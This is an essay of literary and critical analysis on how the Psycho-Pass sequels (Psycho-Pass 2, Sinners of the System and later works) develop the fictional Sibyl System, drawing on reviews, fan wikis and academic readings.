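# How the Psycho-Pass sequels written without Gen Urobuchi extended the Sibyl System

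## The Sibyl System in the first series, and who wrote the sequels

Psycho-Pass is a Japanese animated television series about a police force that detains, and sometimes kills, people for crimes they have not yet committed. Fuji TV broadcast its 22 episodes between October 2012 and March 2013. Katsuyuki Motohiro and Naoyoshi Shiotani directed it at the studio Production I.G. Gen Urobuchi, then best known for the grim magical-girl series Puella Magi Madoka Magica, devised the story and led the writing. It is set in Japan in 2112, where an institution called the Sibyl System reads every citizen's mind and uses the results to govern. Between 2014 and 2020, other writers continued Sibyl's story in two more series, a trilogy of hour-long films and a feature-length finale.

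Besides policing, Sibyl picks each person's career. According to Cervelli's *Mindless happiness*, a close reading of the first series, it also coordinates marriages and has abolished universities, and the government bans the study of history. Most citizens are content, crime has collapsed and everybody has a job. Urobuchi thought of the setting as more than a simple dystopia. In an interview that Nakamura (2017) translates in *Emancipation in postmodernity*, he described a world where control really does save people and make them happy, with distortions on the side that give old-fashioned detectives something to do. But Clements (2016), in *Jonathan Clements asks*, also quotes him calling it "a utopia where people become happy by putting a lid on knowledge".

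### From scan to verdict

Scanners along the streets read the mental state of everyone who passes. The result is the person's Psycho-Pass, which includes a colour and a number. The colour, called the Hue, is clear in a healthy mind and grows cloudier as stress or illness builds up. People watch their Hue as they might watch their weight, and turn to supplements and counselling when it clouds. The heroine, Akane Tsunemori, has a holographic assistant that tells her one morning that her Hue is powder blue.

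The Crime Coefficient is a number that represents a person's propensity to commit crime. Below 100, the police leave people alone. At 100 or above, a person counts as a latent criminal, even if they have committed no crime, and the police may take them to an isolation facility. At 300 or above, the police may kill them on the spot. Nakamura explains the coefficient as the probability that someone will offend, but a number that can exceed 300 cannot be a percentage, and the series shows very little of how Sibyl calculates it.

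Officers carry a gun called the Dominator, and the target's crime coefficient determines what it can do. When an officer points it at someone, the gun scans the target and sends the reading to Sibyl, which sends back a judgment. If the coefficient is under 100, the trigger stays locked. Above that, the gun unlocks as a paralyser, and in the lethal range it changes shape and fires to kill. The officer can decline to shoot but can't choose what a shot would do.

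Two kinds of officer use the Dominator. Inspectors have clear readings and give the orders. Enforcers are latent criminals who do detective work under an Inspector's supervision, and the Inspector may use the Dominator on them if they become a danger. Inspectors can become Enforcers. Shinya Kogami, the Enforcer closest to Tsunemori, was an Inspector until the murder of one of his Enforcers sent his coefficient over the limit.

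In the opening episode, Kogami kills a man who has kidnapped and raped a woman. The ordeal has pushed the victim's own coefficient into the lethal range, so the Dominator unlocks on her too. Kogami is ready to fire, but Tsunemori, on her first day in the job, paralyses him and talks to the woman until her coefficient drops. Another Inspector then stuns the woman rather than killing her. She had done nothing wrong, but Sibyl treated her terror as danger. Because calming her lowered the reading, the coefficient seems to measure a passing state at least as much as a settled character.

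### The man Sibyl could not judge

The Sibyl System makes the opposite error with Shogo Makishima, the first series' antagonist. He arranges murders for other people to commit and commits some himself, but his reading never clouds, a condition the series calls criminally asymptomatic. In episode 11 he holds Tsunemori's friend Yuki hostage in front of her, and her Dominator stays locked. He offers her an ordinary gun, which she can fire without the system's authorization. She cannot bring herself to kill him with it, and he kills Yuki and walks away.

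The label names the condition without explaining it. Makishima has his own theory, which Cervelli quotes at length. He says that the scan infers how a mind works from the body's reactions, that his body approves of everything he does, and that the assessment ignores a person's will. This fits the first episode rather well, because if Sibyl reads inner disturbance, it will rate a terrified victim as dangerous and a killer who feels no disturbance as healthy. But this is a killer's account of himself, and nothing in the series quite confirms it.

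The gap also extends beyond rare people. From episode 14 on, Makishima's circle hands out helmets that copy the low coefficients of bystanders, and a man wearing one kills a woman in public without setting off an alarm. Attacks increase as more people get helmets, and riots break out when citizens fight back. While the police deal with the riots, Makishima breaks into Nona Tower, which houses Sibyl's core.

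His accomplice finds a room of living human brains there. An Enforcer, Shusei Kagari, reaches it too, and Joshu Kasei, the head of the Public Safety Bureau, kills them both. Kasei turns out to be an artificial body that Sibyl's members use to move among people. In episode 17 the brain inside it belongs to Kozaburo Toma, who committed the murders that ended Kogami's career as an Inspector. Toma explains to a captive Makishima that the network consists of criminally asymptomatic people. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Psycho-Pass*, the argument for using them is that their sociopathy helps to offset the system's weaknesses. Making these people judges also deals with Sibyl's inability to judge them.

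Toma invites Makishima to join Sibyl, but Makishima refuses, kills him and escapes. His refusal follows from what he told Tsunemori in episode 11. He wants to see people act on their own will, doubts that those who live by Sibyl's oracle have any value, and would accept judgment only from someone who freely chose to become a murderer. Joining Sibyl would give him power over exactly the people he despises. Kogami wonders whether Makishima acts from a sense of rejection, since Sibyl has never been able to recognize him for what he is, and Cervelli reads his attack on the system as that of a man who could never belong to it. If so, Toma was offering him the belonging he lacked, but on terms he could not respect.

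### What Sibyl wants

Sibyl's concern with appearing perfect is plainest in episode 13, when Inspector Nobuchika Ginoza reports that the Dominators failed against Makishima and Kasei tells him to redo the report. She says, in Nakamura's translation, that for a system "it's more important that people continue to trust that it is perfect" than that it function perfectly. The public knows Sibyl only through the police at the bottom of it, so an officer who doubts his gun could make everyone doubt the social order. Ginoza thinks he is listening to a human superior, but in hindsight the speaker is Sibyl.

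Sibyl acts in line with that speech. Kasei kills Kagari for what he has seen and then orders Ginoza to find out where he has gone. Sibyl is also willing to break its own rules when that suits it, including the coefficient thresholds of 100 and 300 that bind the police. Kasei overrides the limits on a Dominator to shoot Kagari, and in episode 21 Sibyl lets Tsunemori keep hers in paralyser mode whatever the target's coefficient.

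When Sibyl reveals itself to Tsunemori in episode 20, however, it admits that there will always be people it cannot judge. Angry Anime Bitches' fan review *Psycho-Pass Episode 20* (2013) describes its remedy as permitting these people and coexisting with them. Its pursuit of Makishima is part of this approach, since it wants him alive for his brain. In the last episode, according to the synopsis in Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Perfect World*, Tsunemori tells Sibyl that someone will one day pull the plug, and it asks her to keep fighting so that it can evolve.

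These scenes give Sibyl two aims, in a fairly clear order. The first is to protect the public's belief in its perfection, and it will lie and kill to do so. The second is to improve, since it privately knows it is incomplete, and it does this mostly by absorbing whatever it failed to handle. Episode 22 is evidence against reading the original Sibyl as a pure fraud, though episode 13 is hard to square with a Sibyl that honestly strives for perfection. Sibyl never applies its own measure to itself in the first series, and Kirito Kamui, the antagonist of Psycho-Pass 2, starts from that omission.

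### Why Tsunemori keeps the secret

Tsunemori has strong reasons to expose Sibyl, which lets murderers judge people and killed one of her colleagues. In episode 20 she bargains with it instead, offering to bring Makishima in alive if Sibyl withdraws its order to execute Kogami, who has left the force to hunt Makishima himself. She fails because Kogami kills Makishima first. She stays an Inspector anyway and tells nobody what she knows.

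Her reason is partly practical. In episode 22 she concedes that present society cannot hold together without Sibyl, and the helmet riots had just shown her some of what happens when people stop trusting it. Her reason also comes from her view of law. "The law doesn't protect people. People protect the law", she says, and by law she means the accumulated hopes of everyone who ever wanted to live decently, which are much older than Sibyl. SF Encyclopedia notes that Sibyl holds the reverse view. She can therefore serve the law while holding Sibyl in contempt, and she tells Sibyl that creating a law unworthy of protection is the worst insult to law. Sibyl considers her respect for the law reason enough to trust her judgment.

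Scholars disagree about how to interpret Tsunemori's decision to remain within the system. Cervelli sees her as the series' real way out. Makishima attacks Sibyl from outside and Kogami abandons it, but Tsunemori stays close enough to watch it while remaining detached enough to criticise it, betting that people can learn to think again. Nakamura concludes, more gloomily, that people who gain security in this world enter another form of control, and mentions Tsunemori mainly as someone who learns that Sibyl is authoritarian and still remains within it. The episodes support either reading. Tsunemori is relying on the public to think, but she hides the fact it would most need to think about. Urobuchi ends the series without resolving this, leaving his successors with a heroine who has made a promise but has no obvious way to keep it.

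### Who wrote the sequels

Loo (2014) reported in June that Tow Ubukata would oversee the scripts of Psycho-Pass 2, as Urobuchi had for the first series. Chapman and Nelkin (2015), in *Tow Ubukata*, introduce him as one of Japan's premier science fiction novelists and screenwriters, known for Mardock Scramble.

| Work | Release | Writers | Urobuchi's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psycho-Pass | October 2012 to March 2013 | Urobuchi (lead), Makoto Fukami, Aya Takaha | Creator and lead writer |
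| Psycho-Pass 2 | October to December 2014 | Ubukata (lead), Jun Kumagai | Supervisor |
| Psycho-Pass: The Movie | January 2015 | Urobuchi, Fukami | Story and joint script |
| Sinners of the System | January to March 2019 | Ryo Yoshigami (Case 1), Fukami (Cases 2 and 3) | No script |
| Psycho-Pass 3 | October to December 2019 | Ubukata (lead), Fukami, Yoshigami | Creator's credit only |
| First Inspector | March 2020 | Ubukata | No script |

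Urobuchi wrote none of the scripts for Psycho-Pass 2, but he remained on its staff. A 2014 staff announcement, Tokyo Otaku Mode's *Tow Ubukata Joins Staff of Psycho-Pass 2 as Series Composer*, lists him as "story planner and scenario director", which sounds like a substantial role in the plot. Psycho-Pass Wiki's fan-maintained *Anime Season 2* lists him beside Motohiro under "Planning Supervision", which could mean anything from reading every draft to lending his name. We can't tell from these titles alone how much of the second series is his. The safest description is that Ubukata wrote it and Urobuchi had some chance to object.

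Urobuchi returned as a writer for the 2015 film, which opened three weeks after Psycho-Pass 2 ended. In the film, Tsunemori follows Kogami to a war-torn Southeast Asian state that is importing Sibyl. She discovers that Sibyl engineered the crisis there and that the country's leader is one of its androids. Sibyl agrees to her demand for a free election, which the android wins.

That film also constrained the second series. Ubukata has said that he was asked to expand the setting, and that he worked with the scenarios of both the first series and the film to hand. Presumably he had to leave Tsunemori and Sibyl roughly where Urobuchi's film would pick them up. He had little time, but enough to talk with the original staff, and Shiotani helped with the final episode. Shiotani said the second series was harder to make than the first because of the show's "inflexibility", meaning that everything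 new had to agree with what was already there.

Fukami had written for the first series and co-written the film, so the 2019 works still had one of the original writers, even without Urobuchi. Shiotani directed every title in the table, sharing the job with Motohiro on the first series and the film and with Kiyotaka Suzuki on Psycho-Pass 2. All the Anime's *Naoyoshi Shiotani Interview* lists both Urobuchi and Ubukata among his collaborators.

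Shiotani's stated aims changed over the years. He felt the television series had dwelt on Sibyl and Tsunemori's point of view, so he planned Sinners of the System around other characters and set its stories outside Tokyo. He also used it to bridge the gap to Psycho-Pass 3 and to try out that series' production methods. He had the idea for the third series in 2015, after the film. It would have a mostly new cast and deal with problems in present-day Japan, above all its poor treatment of immigrants. Ubukata planned the story around the themes of economics, politics and religion, and asked that Fukami alone write the two new leads. First Inspector pits those leads against Bifrost, a secret organisation that operates unseen by Sibyl. Shiotani said he wanted it to return to the relationship between people and the system, this time with more attention to the people who oppose it.

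## Psycho-Pass 2: judging a group as one person, and Sibyl judging itself

Psycho-Pass 2 has eleven episodes, half the length of the first series, and begins about a year and a half later. Tsunemori now leads her unit. Her junior partner, Mika Shimotsuki, trusts Sibyl completely and distrusts Tsunemori. In the opening case, a bomber's Crime Coefficient falls from the edge of the lethal range to a level that no longer concerns the police, and he says somebody helped him. Someone also leaves the message "WC?" at crime scenes, which Tsunemori works out stands for "What color?" The helper is Kirito Kamui, who wants to ask Sibyl that question about itself. Ubukata told Chapman and Nelkin that Kamui appears in order to reveal a flaw in Sibyl that shows the system might someday disappear.

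### Why the scanners miss Kamui

In 2099 a plane carrying a school party crashed into a mountain, and Kamui was the only one of 185 children to survive. A surgeon working for the Togane Foundation, which held the patent on a new kind of transplant surgery, rebuilt him with parts from the other 184, including pieces of seven children's brains. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki, the transplanted parts and their donors' personalities slowly integrated, and Kamui became a "ghost" to Sibyl.

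A scanner pointed at Kamui gives no reading at all, whereas Makishima's scans always came back clear. Sibyl assigns one Psycho-Pass to each person, and Kamui is several people. *No Rest for the Wicked* (Aparisi-França, 2020) explains that Sibyl had no means of judging anything that resembled itself. Sibyl tried to recruit Makishima, but Tsunemori deduces in episode 7 that it has decided it cannot integrate Kamui.

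The explanation is hard to accept. In *Psycho-Pass 2 Episode 11*, one of a series of weekly reviews for Anime News Network, Chapman objects that a body made from several people shouldn't confuse the system, and that Kamui never shows the divided mind that might. Ubukata wrote Kamui with split personalities but said they were very difficult to animate. The brain tissue is probably what matters. Some of Kamui's followers receive the faces and organs of officials he has had killed, and Sibyl then mistakes the followers for those officials. In *Psycho-Pass 2 Episode 8*, Chapman infers that the scan must read the Psycho-Pass from the brain, though Sibyl apparently identifies people by other means.

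Kamui can also clear other people's Hues, and critics disagreed about whether he should be able to. Chapman, in *Psycho-Pass 2 Episode 7*, thought he did this by transplanting organs from healthy citizens, and called it an insult to the show's themes. The next episode showed that he uses drugs and a kind of brainwashing, and Chapman conceded that this fits the show's rules. Creamer, in *Psycho-Pass 2 BD+DVD*, another Anime News Network review, still objects that if the right drugs can clear anyone, any criminal can have the power that made Makishima special. That's true, but the helmets in the first series had already given other criminals that power.

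### Testing the gun

Kamui learns how the Dominator works by trying it on people. In the first episode he paralyses an Inspector, Mizue Shisui, with a drug and uses her hand to fire her Dominator at her own Enforcer. The weapon evidently works without an Inspector's consent as long as her hand is holding it. He later transplants one of her eyes into his own socket, which lets him operate a Dominator himself. Sibyl never cancels Shisui's authorisation, even after Tsunemori confronts Kasei about it. Chapman found this absurd, and it is hard to defend in a system so concerned with control.

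In episode 4 one of Kamui's followers takes hostages in a mental care facility and starts killing them. The follower's coefficient stays low while the hostages' terror raises theirs, much like the first series' opening case on a larger scale. When another police unit arrives, its officers kill the remaining hostages, including an Inspector, Risa Aoyanagi, because their coefficients are now in the lethal range. Her death shows Kamui, who wanted to know whether Inspectors were exempt, that they are not.

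To get more guns, Kamui turns factory drones into weapons and has members of the public steer them through a mobile game. The players don't know that their targets are real. In the confusion he goes after Enforcers who have strayed from their Inspectors. Then he floods a subway and takes 500 passengers hostage. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Gauging the Soul*, he fires Dominators there to overload Sibyl and get into its bypass system. Kasei orders Tsunemori to set off explosives that would kill him and all the hostages, but Tsunemori contacts him instead. He stops the detonation and releases the passengers, and she leads him to Sibyl.

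Creamer mocks this stretch of the season as a string of idle questions, such as whether a Dominator can judge an Enforcer or an Inspector, each answered with a spray of blood. Richard Eisenbeis, reviewing the series for Kotaku Australia, thought the experiments were the most interesting thing about it, because Kamui is working out the system's rules one killing at a time. Creamer is right about the gore, but each test shows Kamui that rank gives no protection from a reading. He tries the gun on an Enforcer, learns that it works on an Inspector, and finally aims it at the head of the bureau and at Sibyl's own brains.

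### The case against Sibyl

Kasei meets them on the way. The brain inside her artificial body now belongs to Misako Togane, who filed the patents for the surgery that made Kamui. He asks whether Sibyl can see "our color", and then dares it to question its own. Put as a series of steps, his argument runs like this:

1. Sibyl's authority rests on its ability to judge everyone.
2. Sibyl cannot judge Kamui, because he is several people at once.
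3. To judge him, it would have to accept a group as one subject with one reading, a collective Psycho-Pass.
4. Sibyl is itself a group of minds acting as one.
5. So if it can judge Kamui it can judge itself, and it must.

Episode 9 is named after the omnipotence paradox, the puzzle behind this. Can an all-powerful being make a stone too heavy for it to lift? Either way, there is something it cannot do. Eisenbeis points out that Sibyl claims to be all-judging rather than all-powerful, so the question becomes whether it can judge itself, and what would follow if it deserved punishment.

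The two puzzles aren't quite alike. A common reply to the original is that omnipotence doesn't include doing what is logically impossible. Sibyl can't use that reply, because a judge can assess herself without contradiction, just as a doctor can take her own temperature. Sibyl's difficulty is practical. If it refuses to judge itself, its claim to judge everyone is false, and if it agrees, it may have to convict itself. Kamui's challenge is therefore a dilemma, which leaves room for an answer that a true paradox wouldn't.

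Sibyl could also reject Kamui's reasoning at the start, because its hold on Japan depends on people believing that it judges everyone, and nobody outside the building can hear him. The Sibyl of the first series would surely have lied, made an exception for itself or blown him up, and Kasei has just tried the last of these. Chapman complains that Sibyl now gives in to sheer machine logic. Aparisi-França offers a better motive, which is that Sibyl acts only when directly threatened. Kamui is standing there with a working Dominator. Accepting his argument would also give Sibyl something it wants, since only a collective reading would let it condemn him under its own rules.

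The step from one composite man to groups in general is weaker. Sibyl could have adopted a narrow rule for several brains joined in one body or machine. That rule would have covered only Kamui and Sibyl, so his challenge to Sibyl would have been just as strong, and the question of how to judge a company or a crowd would have stayed open. Chapman says that the season never shows an equivalent of Kamui in society at large, and this seems right. Eisenbeis supplies the missing case himself when he observes that good people can belong to a bad group, which is a real problem but a different one from the problem Kamui poses.

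### Sibyl's answer

Kamui reads Kasei's Crime Coefficient as 325.7 and kills her. At the core, Sibyl acknowledges him and authorises the collective Psycho-Pass. Psycho-Pass Wiki's *What Color?* gives the next readings, on Sibyl's brains, as 307.4 and then 0. Between those readings, Sibyl destroys some of its members because it has announced that it will discard any elements that raise its coefficient. Kamui's own collective reading is above 400. Sibyl tells Tsunemori to execute him, but she arrests him instead. He dies soon afterwards in a shootout with her Enforcer Sakuya Togane, Misako's son, who has been trying all season to cloud Tsunemori's Hue.

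Sibyl thus passes a test that Kamui fails, though both began above 300. Chapman explains that Sibyl can eliminate its worst brains and carry on, while Kamui can't remove his because his parts share one body. The collective reading therefore favours any group that can expel people, and Sibyl can also replace the ones it loses.

The series appears to give no formula for a group's score. Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Crime Coefficient* says only that Sibyl calculates an individual's number from stress and other biological readings. The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate two simple rules, the average of the members' readings and the highest reading, with the usual limits of 100 and 300.

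| Members' readings | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40 and 360 | 140 | 360 |
| 20 and 40, after the third member is removed | 30 | 40 |
| Nine people at 10 and one at 360 | 45 | 360 |
| 90, 90 and 90 | 90 | 90 |

If the police judge the first group by its average, they may stun and detain all three people, but if they use its highest reading, they may kill all three, including the one who scores 20. Removing one member clears the group under either rule. Averaging also lets a dangerous person hide in a large enough crowd of calm people, as in the third row. Using the highest reading prevents this, but a group then fails only when one member would have failed alone, so the rule just adds more people to punish. Aparisi-França raises the moral problem through Kamui, asking how anyone could kill a guilty conscience that shares a body with an innocent one.

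Under either rule, a group whose members are all clear is also clear, because neither an average nor a maximum can exceed the highest individual reading. Yet this is the kind of group Eisenbeis has in mind, decent people who do harm together. Adding up the readings would condemn the three people at 90, whose total is 270, but it would also condemn a hundred people at 5 each, and therefore every full train.

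Sibyl's own reading of 307.4 is hard to explain as an average. Chapman mentions a dozen destroyed brains, and Aparisi-França puts the network at a few hundred minds. If 12 of 200 brains had produced that reading while the rest were at 0, those 12 would have needed to average more than 5,000. The highest reading in the episode is Sakuya Togane's, at 899. The highest-reading rule fits only if some of Sibyl's brains were individually above 300, but in the first series its brains came from people whose readings never clouded. So either Sibyl's membership has changed, or the collective reading measures something about how minds work together that no individual scan picks up. The second possibility is more interesting and would answer Eisenbeis's problem, but the finale doesn't develop it.

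### Did the season break the rules?

In a review of the finale, Chapman accuses Ubukata of rewriting three rules and gives the episode an F. The charge about membership is the most convincing, since Sibyl should have had nothing to purge if all its members were still criminally asymptomatic. Chapman writes as though Kamui found several brains above 300, but the wiki lists 307.4 as Sibyl's reading. A true group reading might make the scene consistent with the rules, but it would need to be explained.

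Another criticism is that people can now gain or lose criminally asymptomatic status. Misako Togane once qualified for Sibyl but has a Crime Coefficient of 325.7, and her son, who was also asymptomatic, ends at 899. Chapman says that nothing explains either change. *WHAT COLOR?*, a fan review on Random Curiosity, finds the finale's account of the son satisfactory. The first series never explained the condition, so it's hard to say that it can't change, but Makishima's whole story depended on his being unable to lose it.

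Chapman is less convincing about Sibyl's aims, claiming that the original Sibyl wanted only to look perfect and that Ubukata turned it into a logical council sincerely trying to become perfect. Kasei's order to Ginoza to rewrite his report supports the first half of this claim. But according to Psycho-Pass Wiki's summary of the first series' last episode, Sibyl hopes for a form of government that citizens would enjoy even after learning what it is, and wants Tsunemori as sample data for this. Sibyl therefore already had the ambition to improve before Ubukata arrived, and he changed how readily it acts on that ambition when doing so harms itself.

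He also gave Sibyl the kind of citizen it was hoping for. When Kasei shows Shimotsuki the truth, her Hue stays clear. Eisenbeis admires this as a portrait of an average member of that society, who has been taught to despise criminals but can still persuade herself that rule by criminal brains makes sense. Chapman thought the writers simply despised Shimotsuki. Her acceptance is hardly a triumph for Sibyl, because she accepts it out of fear and habit and hides her part in the murder of Tsunemori's grandmother, but Sibyl measures only whether her Hue is clear.

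### What is wrong with Sibyl

Chapman's complaints about rules rest on a moral objection. Chapman argues that the first series condemned Sibyl for existing, while Psycho-Pass 2 condemns it "because it isn't perfect", which implies that a better Sibyl would be fine. Creamer, who also gives the season an F, goes further and says it has no theme. He calls Kamui's stitched body and his drugs "scifi gimmicks", and thinks Ubukata likes rules for their own sake where Urobuchi used them to say something about people. Shiotani, the director, made a friendlier version of the same contrast when he told All the Anime that Ubukata is "a detail person" who plans the start, middle and end, while Urobuchi leaves the middle to his mood. Even so, Ubukata was rewriting scripts for Psycho-Pass 2 during voice recording.

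Creamer's verdict seems too harsh. The season does have a theme, whether a judge should be subject to its own judgment, and pursues it from the first "WC?" to the last reading. Chapman's objection is harder to answer. Kamui's question assumes that the readings are valid, because he wants Sibyl measured with its own instrument, and Sibyl can satisfy him by improving its number. Even a reading of 0 wouldn't address the objection that it's wrong to shoot people for their state of mind. Tsunemori does keep some of her old opposition, telling Kasei at the end that people determine society's future. Ubukata told Chapman and Nelkin both that Kamui's flaw points to Sibyl's possible end and that Tsunemori is making Sibyl evolve.

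Critics agreed more about Kamui. Eisenbeis, who called the season excellent, still thought Kamui goes from a terrifying figure to little more than a device for raising the paradox. The production staff considered him a weaker antagonist than Makishima and thought Kogami would have caught him easily. Random Curiosity's reviewer liked how unusual he was and credited him with changing the system, but felt eleven episodes were too few for so many revelations.

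Legal scholars have been more interested in his challenge than in his character. Siddiqui (2026), in *Law and Algorithmic Futures in Psycho-Pass*, treats it as a demand for algorithmic accountability, meaning a way to question the judging tool as well as its individual verdicts. He connects this demand to software that police and public agencies already use. He reads a Dominator pointed at Sibyl as suggesting a future in which citizens take back the authority they have given to an algorithm. But he admits, drawing on an earlier study by Daniel Hourigan, that citizens have no part in what actually happens.

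That admission is strong evidence against the hopeful reading. Sibyl audits itself in private, with its own instrument, and destroys whatever the audit finds. Tsunemori is the only witness who could tell the public, and she still keeps the secret. *The symptoms of the just* (Hourigan, 2018) describes Sibyl as a legal formalism detached from social recognition. Sibyl applies rules but has abolished the courts, and wider recognition of what it is would threaten its legitimacy. Kamui makes the rules more consistent but does not address the lack of social recognition. Siddiqui calls this outcome recuperation, meaning that an institution survives a radical challenge by absorbing it.

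Sibyl absorbs this challenge by resolving to learn to judge groups. Chapman dismissed the resolution as too vague to mean anything, but the franchise eventually used the idea. Siddiqui notes that the 2023 film Psycho-Pass: Providence introduces a Conflict Coefficient, which rates whole communities by how likely they are to come into conflict. Kamui wanted a group reading so that somebody could judge the rulers, but in the film Sibyl judges groups among the people it rules.

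## Sinners of the System: the harm Sibyl permits and the people who check it

Shiotani meant the three Sinners of the System films to focus on characters, so they add less to how Sibyl works than the series do. They introduce no new kind of reading or mind that the scanners miss. The first film is the most relevant here because Sibyl knowingly lets people die in it, and the Inspector who intervenes is the one who trusts Sibyl most.

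### The prison in Aomori

Case 1, Crime and Punishment, takes place in February 2117. A drugged woman gives herself up to the Tokyo police with a Crime Coefficient that would normally get her killed at once. Izumi Yasaka is a counsellor at Sanctuary, an experimental prison for latent criminals in northern Japan. Tsunemori's superiors order her to send Yasaka straight back. Tsunemori complies, but has Shimotsuki escort Yasaka with two Enforcers, Yayoi Kunizuka and Ginoza, who was demoted from Inspector by the end of the first series.

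Sanctuary looks like an answer to a problem Sibyl has never solved. Many latent criminals have done nothing wrong, yet if therapy and medication fail, they stay in isolation for good. At Sanctuary they live and work together in harmony. Eisenbeis, who reviewed the film for Anime News Network, notes that most of them have Crime Coefficients below 90, under the limit for detention. They also do useful work in the mine beneath the prison.

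The harmony comes from a drug. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Kyoka Tsujigai*, Tsujigai, the prison's supervisor, developed it with a colleague to induce group-think, and combining it with hypnotherapy gives her complete power over people. The inmates dig up buried nuclear waste without protective suits, and the radiation kills them. Tsujigai regards latent criminals as less than human and believes she is serving her country. According to the wiki, Akira Karasuma, the politician behind Sanctuary, hides the crimes for the good of society.

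Yasaka found out when she noticed the drug in the food of Takeya Kukuri, a boy in her care. She began taking it herself and recorded her findings. Tsujigai's colleague helped her escape, but according to Psycho-Pass Wiki, an overdose had by then temporarily disordered her brain. Sibyl therefore rated her as one of the most dangerous people in Japan, although it rated the dying inmates as fairly healthy. She had deliberately drawn the police to herself, hoping they would follow her trail back to the boy.

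Shimotsuki and Ginoza learn at the end that Sibyl knew what the supervisor was doing, and that the waste under the prison was Sibyl's own. The supervisor's method resembles earlier ways of fooling the scanners, like the helmets in the first series and Kamui's drugs in the second, but a better scanner would not have saved the inmates, because Sibyl already knew about the harm and allowed it.

Eisenbeis attributes Sibyl's tolerance to its caring far more about results than about means, which is why it leaves the prison largely to itself. A low coefficient matters only as a sign of something else, presumably a healthy mind that is unlikely to hurt anyone. When people start aiming at a measure, it stops being a good one, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Sanctuary uses a drug to keep inmates' coefficients low, so the coefficients no longer show how the staff treat anybody. The collective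 Psycho-Pass wouldn't help either. The drugged inmates are probably the closest thing in the sequels to a crowd with a single mind, but if they all read below 90, their average does too.

In Sibyl's defence, the alternative for these people was isolation, possibly for life. Eisenbeis thinks Sibyl sincerely sees itself as a force for good and keeps looking for new treatments because it owes latent criminals a peaceful life too. That might excuse the drug, and even the work, but not the missing suits. The phrase "results over means" is also rather lenient on Sibyl, because the workers' deaths are results too, and Sanctuary is a success only if latent criminals' lives don't count.

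### How a believer turns on the prison

Shimotsuki is an unlikely person to object. Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Mika Shimotsuki* traces her hatred of latent criminals to her schooldays, when a fellow pupil murdered two of her friends. Learning Sibyl's true nature made her more obedient. Eisenbeis says Tsunemori would try to talk a target's coefficient down, while Shimotsuki just shoots, and her own reading doesn't change. At first she sees Yasaka as a criminal who can be killed without hesitation. She changes her mind when she learns that Yasaka did it all for the boy, because she respects no motive more than protecting someone you love.

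She records Tsujigai confessing and lets the inmates hear it. She reads Tsujigai's Crime Coefficient as 421 and kills her, and the inmates riot. Osmond (2019), in *Sinners of the System*, warns that some viewers will object to a villain's downfall that depends on such an old trick, presumably the recorded confession, but he thinks it suits the character's assumptions.

In Eisenbeis's reading, Shimotsuki still believes that Sibyl is infallible, but she sees that its attempts to evolve could make it less perfect, and she won't allow that. Taken strictly, these beliefs contradict each other, since an infallible system wouldn't make itself worse. They make more sense if her faith is in Sibyl's purpose. Sibyl is supposed to protect people, so a prison that works them to death goes against that purpose, even with Sibyl's consent. She hardly has to disobey Sibyl, because a reading of 421 entitles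 her to kill the supervisor under its own rules.

Osmond is less impressed with Shimotsuki. He thinks viewers see only that her manic nature can serve good ends as easily as bad ones, not a better side of her. He is partly right, because she had to find one latent criminal admirable before the rest could benefit. She probably wouldn't have cared about an inmate with no child to protect. Still, according to the wiki, she treats latent criminals more humanely from then on, though she continues to trust Sibyl completely.

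The wiki also compares her to Raskolnikov, who commits murder in the Dostoevsky novel that gives the film its title and finds redemption through a devout prostitute. Tsujigai seems closer to Raskolnikov before his redemption, since he too had persuaded himself that killing a worthless person could serve a greater good. A third character, the prison's security chief, has Raskolnikov's first name, Rodion. He is a latent criminal who shares her contempt for latent criminals.

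Critics liked the film, with reservations. Eisenbeis gave it a B+, mostly for Shimotsuki, and found the climax ridiculous because one character survives several blows and falls that should kill him. The blog Hogan Reviews called the writing an improvement on Psycho-Pass 2 but no match for the original, and complained that most of the villains had no personality beyond their evil smirks. Osmond found all three films absorbing, though he was writing for their British distributor's blog. Only the complaint about the villains affects the argument, because a supervisor who was kind to her inmates and had a decent case for Sanctuary would have tested Shimotsuki's faith much harder.

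### The army and the border

Case 2, First Guardian, goes back to 2112. Teppei Sugo, later an Enforcer in Tsunemori's unit, flies drones for the army from Okinawa. During a strike abroad, he obeys an order to abandon the troops on the ground and loses his friend Itsuki Otomo. Three months later, an armed drone attacks the Ministry of Defence. Tomomi Masaoka, an Enforcer and Ginoza's father, investigates with Risa Aoyanagi, the Inspector who dies in Psycho-Pass 2. They find that the army had tested a biological weapon on the enemy and killed its own strike team with it. Otomo had known beforehand and left his memories in an android to avenge him. His wife Rin tries to kill the commander, who kills her. The police then scan the commander and kill him.

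He had sacrificed his troops abroad, out of reach of the street scanners, and Sibyl punishes him only after the police come looking for somebody else. Sugo, whose only fault was following an order, becomes a latent criminal from the stress. Psycho-Pass Wiki's *First Guardian* says Aoyanagi's decency helped him become an Enforcer, and notes that he unknowingly kills her in Psycho-Pass 2. In a 2018 version of his article, Osmond called this the stronger of the first two films and singled out its anger at soldiers who never see the carnage they cause. Under Sibyl, not seeing the bodies may also give a soldier a better chance of keeping a clear Hue.

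In Case 3, On the Other Side of Love and Hate, Kogami is working as a mercenary in the Himalayas, beyond Sibyl's territory. He rescues a busload of refugees, including a half-Japanese girl named Tenzing, who asks him to teach her to fight so she can avenge her parents. Most of the film is about what he owes her, given what he lost by taking revenge on Makishima. Sibyl's connection to the story is Frederica Hanashiro of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, who says she is looking for Japanese people stranded overseas and can bring them home if their Hues are good.

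Whether a Japanese person can return home thus depends on a scan. Kogami is a latent criminal who fled the country after killing a man, but Hanashiro takes him back because he agrees to work for her. She also tries to recruit Sugo by promising him freedom. The government judges refugees by their readings but makes exceptions for people whose skills it needs.

### Who watches Sibyl

Sibyl has been able to judge itself since Kamui's challenge. Eisenbeis argues that it still recognises the need for an outside view, and he calls Tsunemori the answer to "who watches the watchers?" She suits the role because she thinks Sibyl is inherently flawed but knows that ordinary people would suffer terribly if it fell. Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Joshu Kasei* says that she considers Sibyl the least bad solution for the time being and sometimes defies Kasei's orders.

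Sanctuary supports this argument better than Eisenbeis's own case does. Sibyl audits itself with the Crime Coefficient, so it can find only faults the coefficient shows. A few years after bringing its own reading down to 0, it was letting prisoners die because of its waste. Anyone who thinks killing prisoners is wrong, whatever the readings, would have seen the problem immediately.

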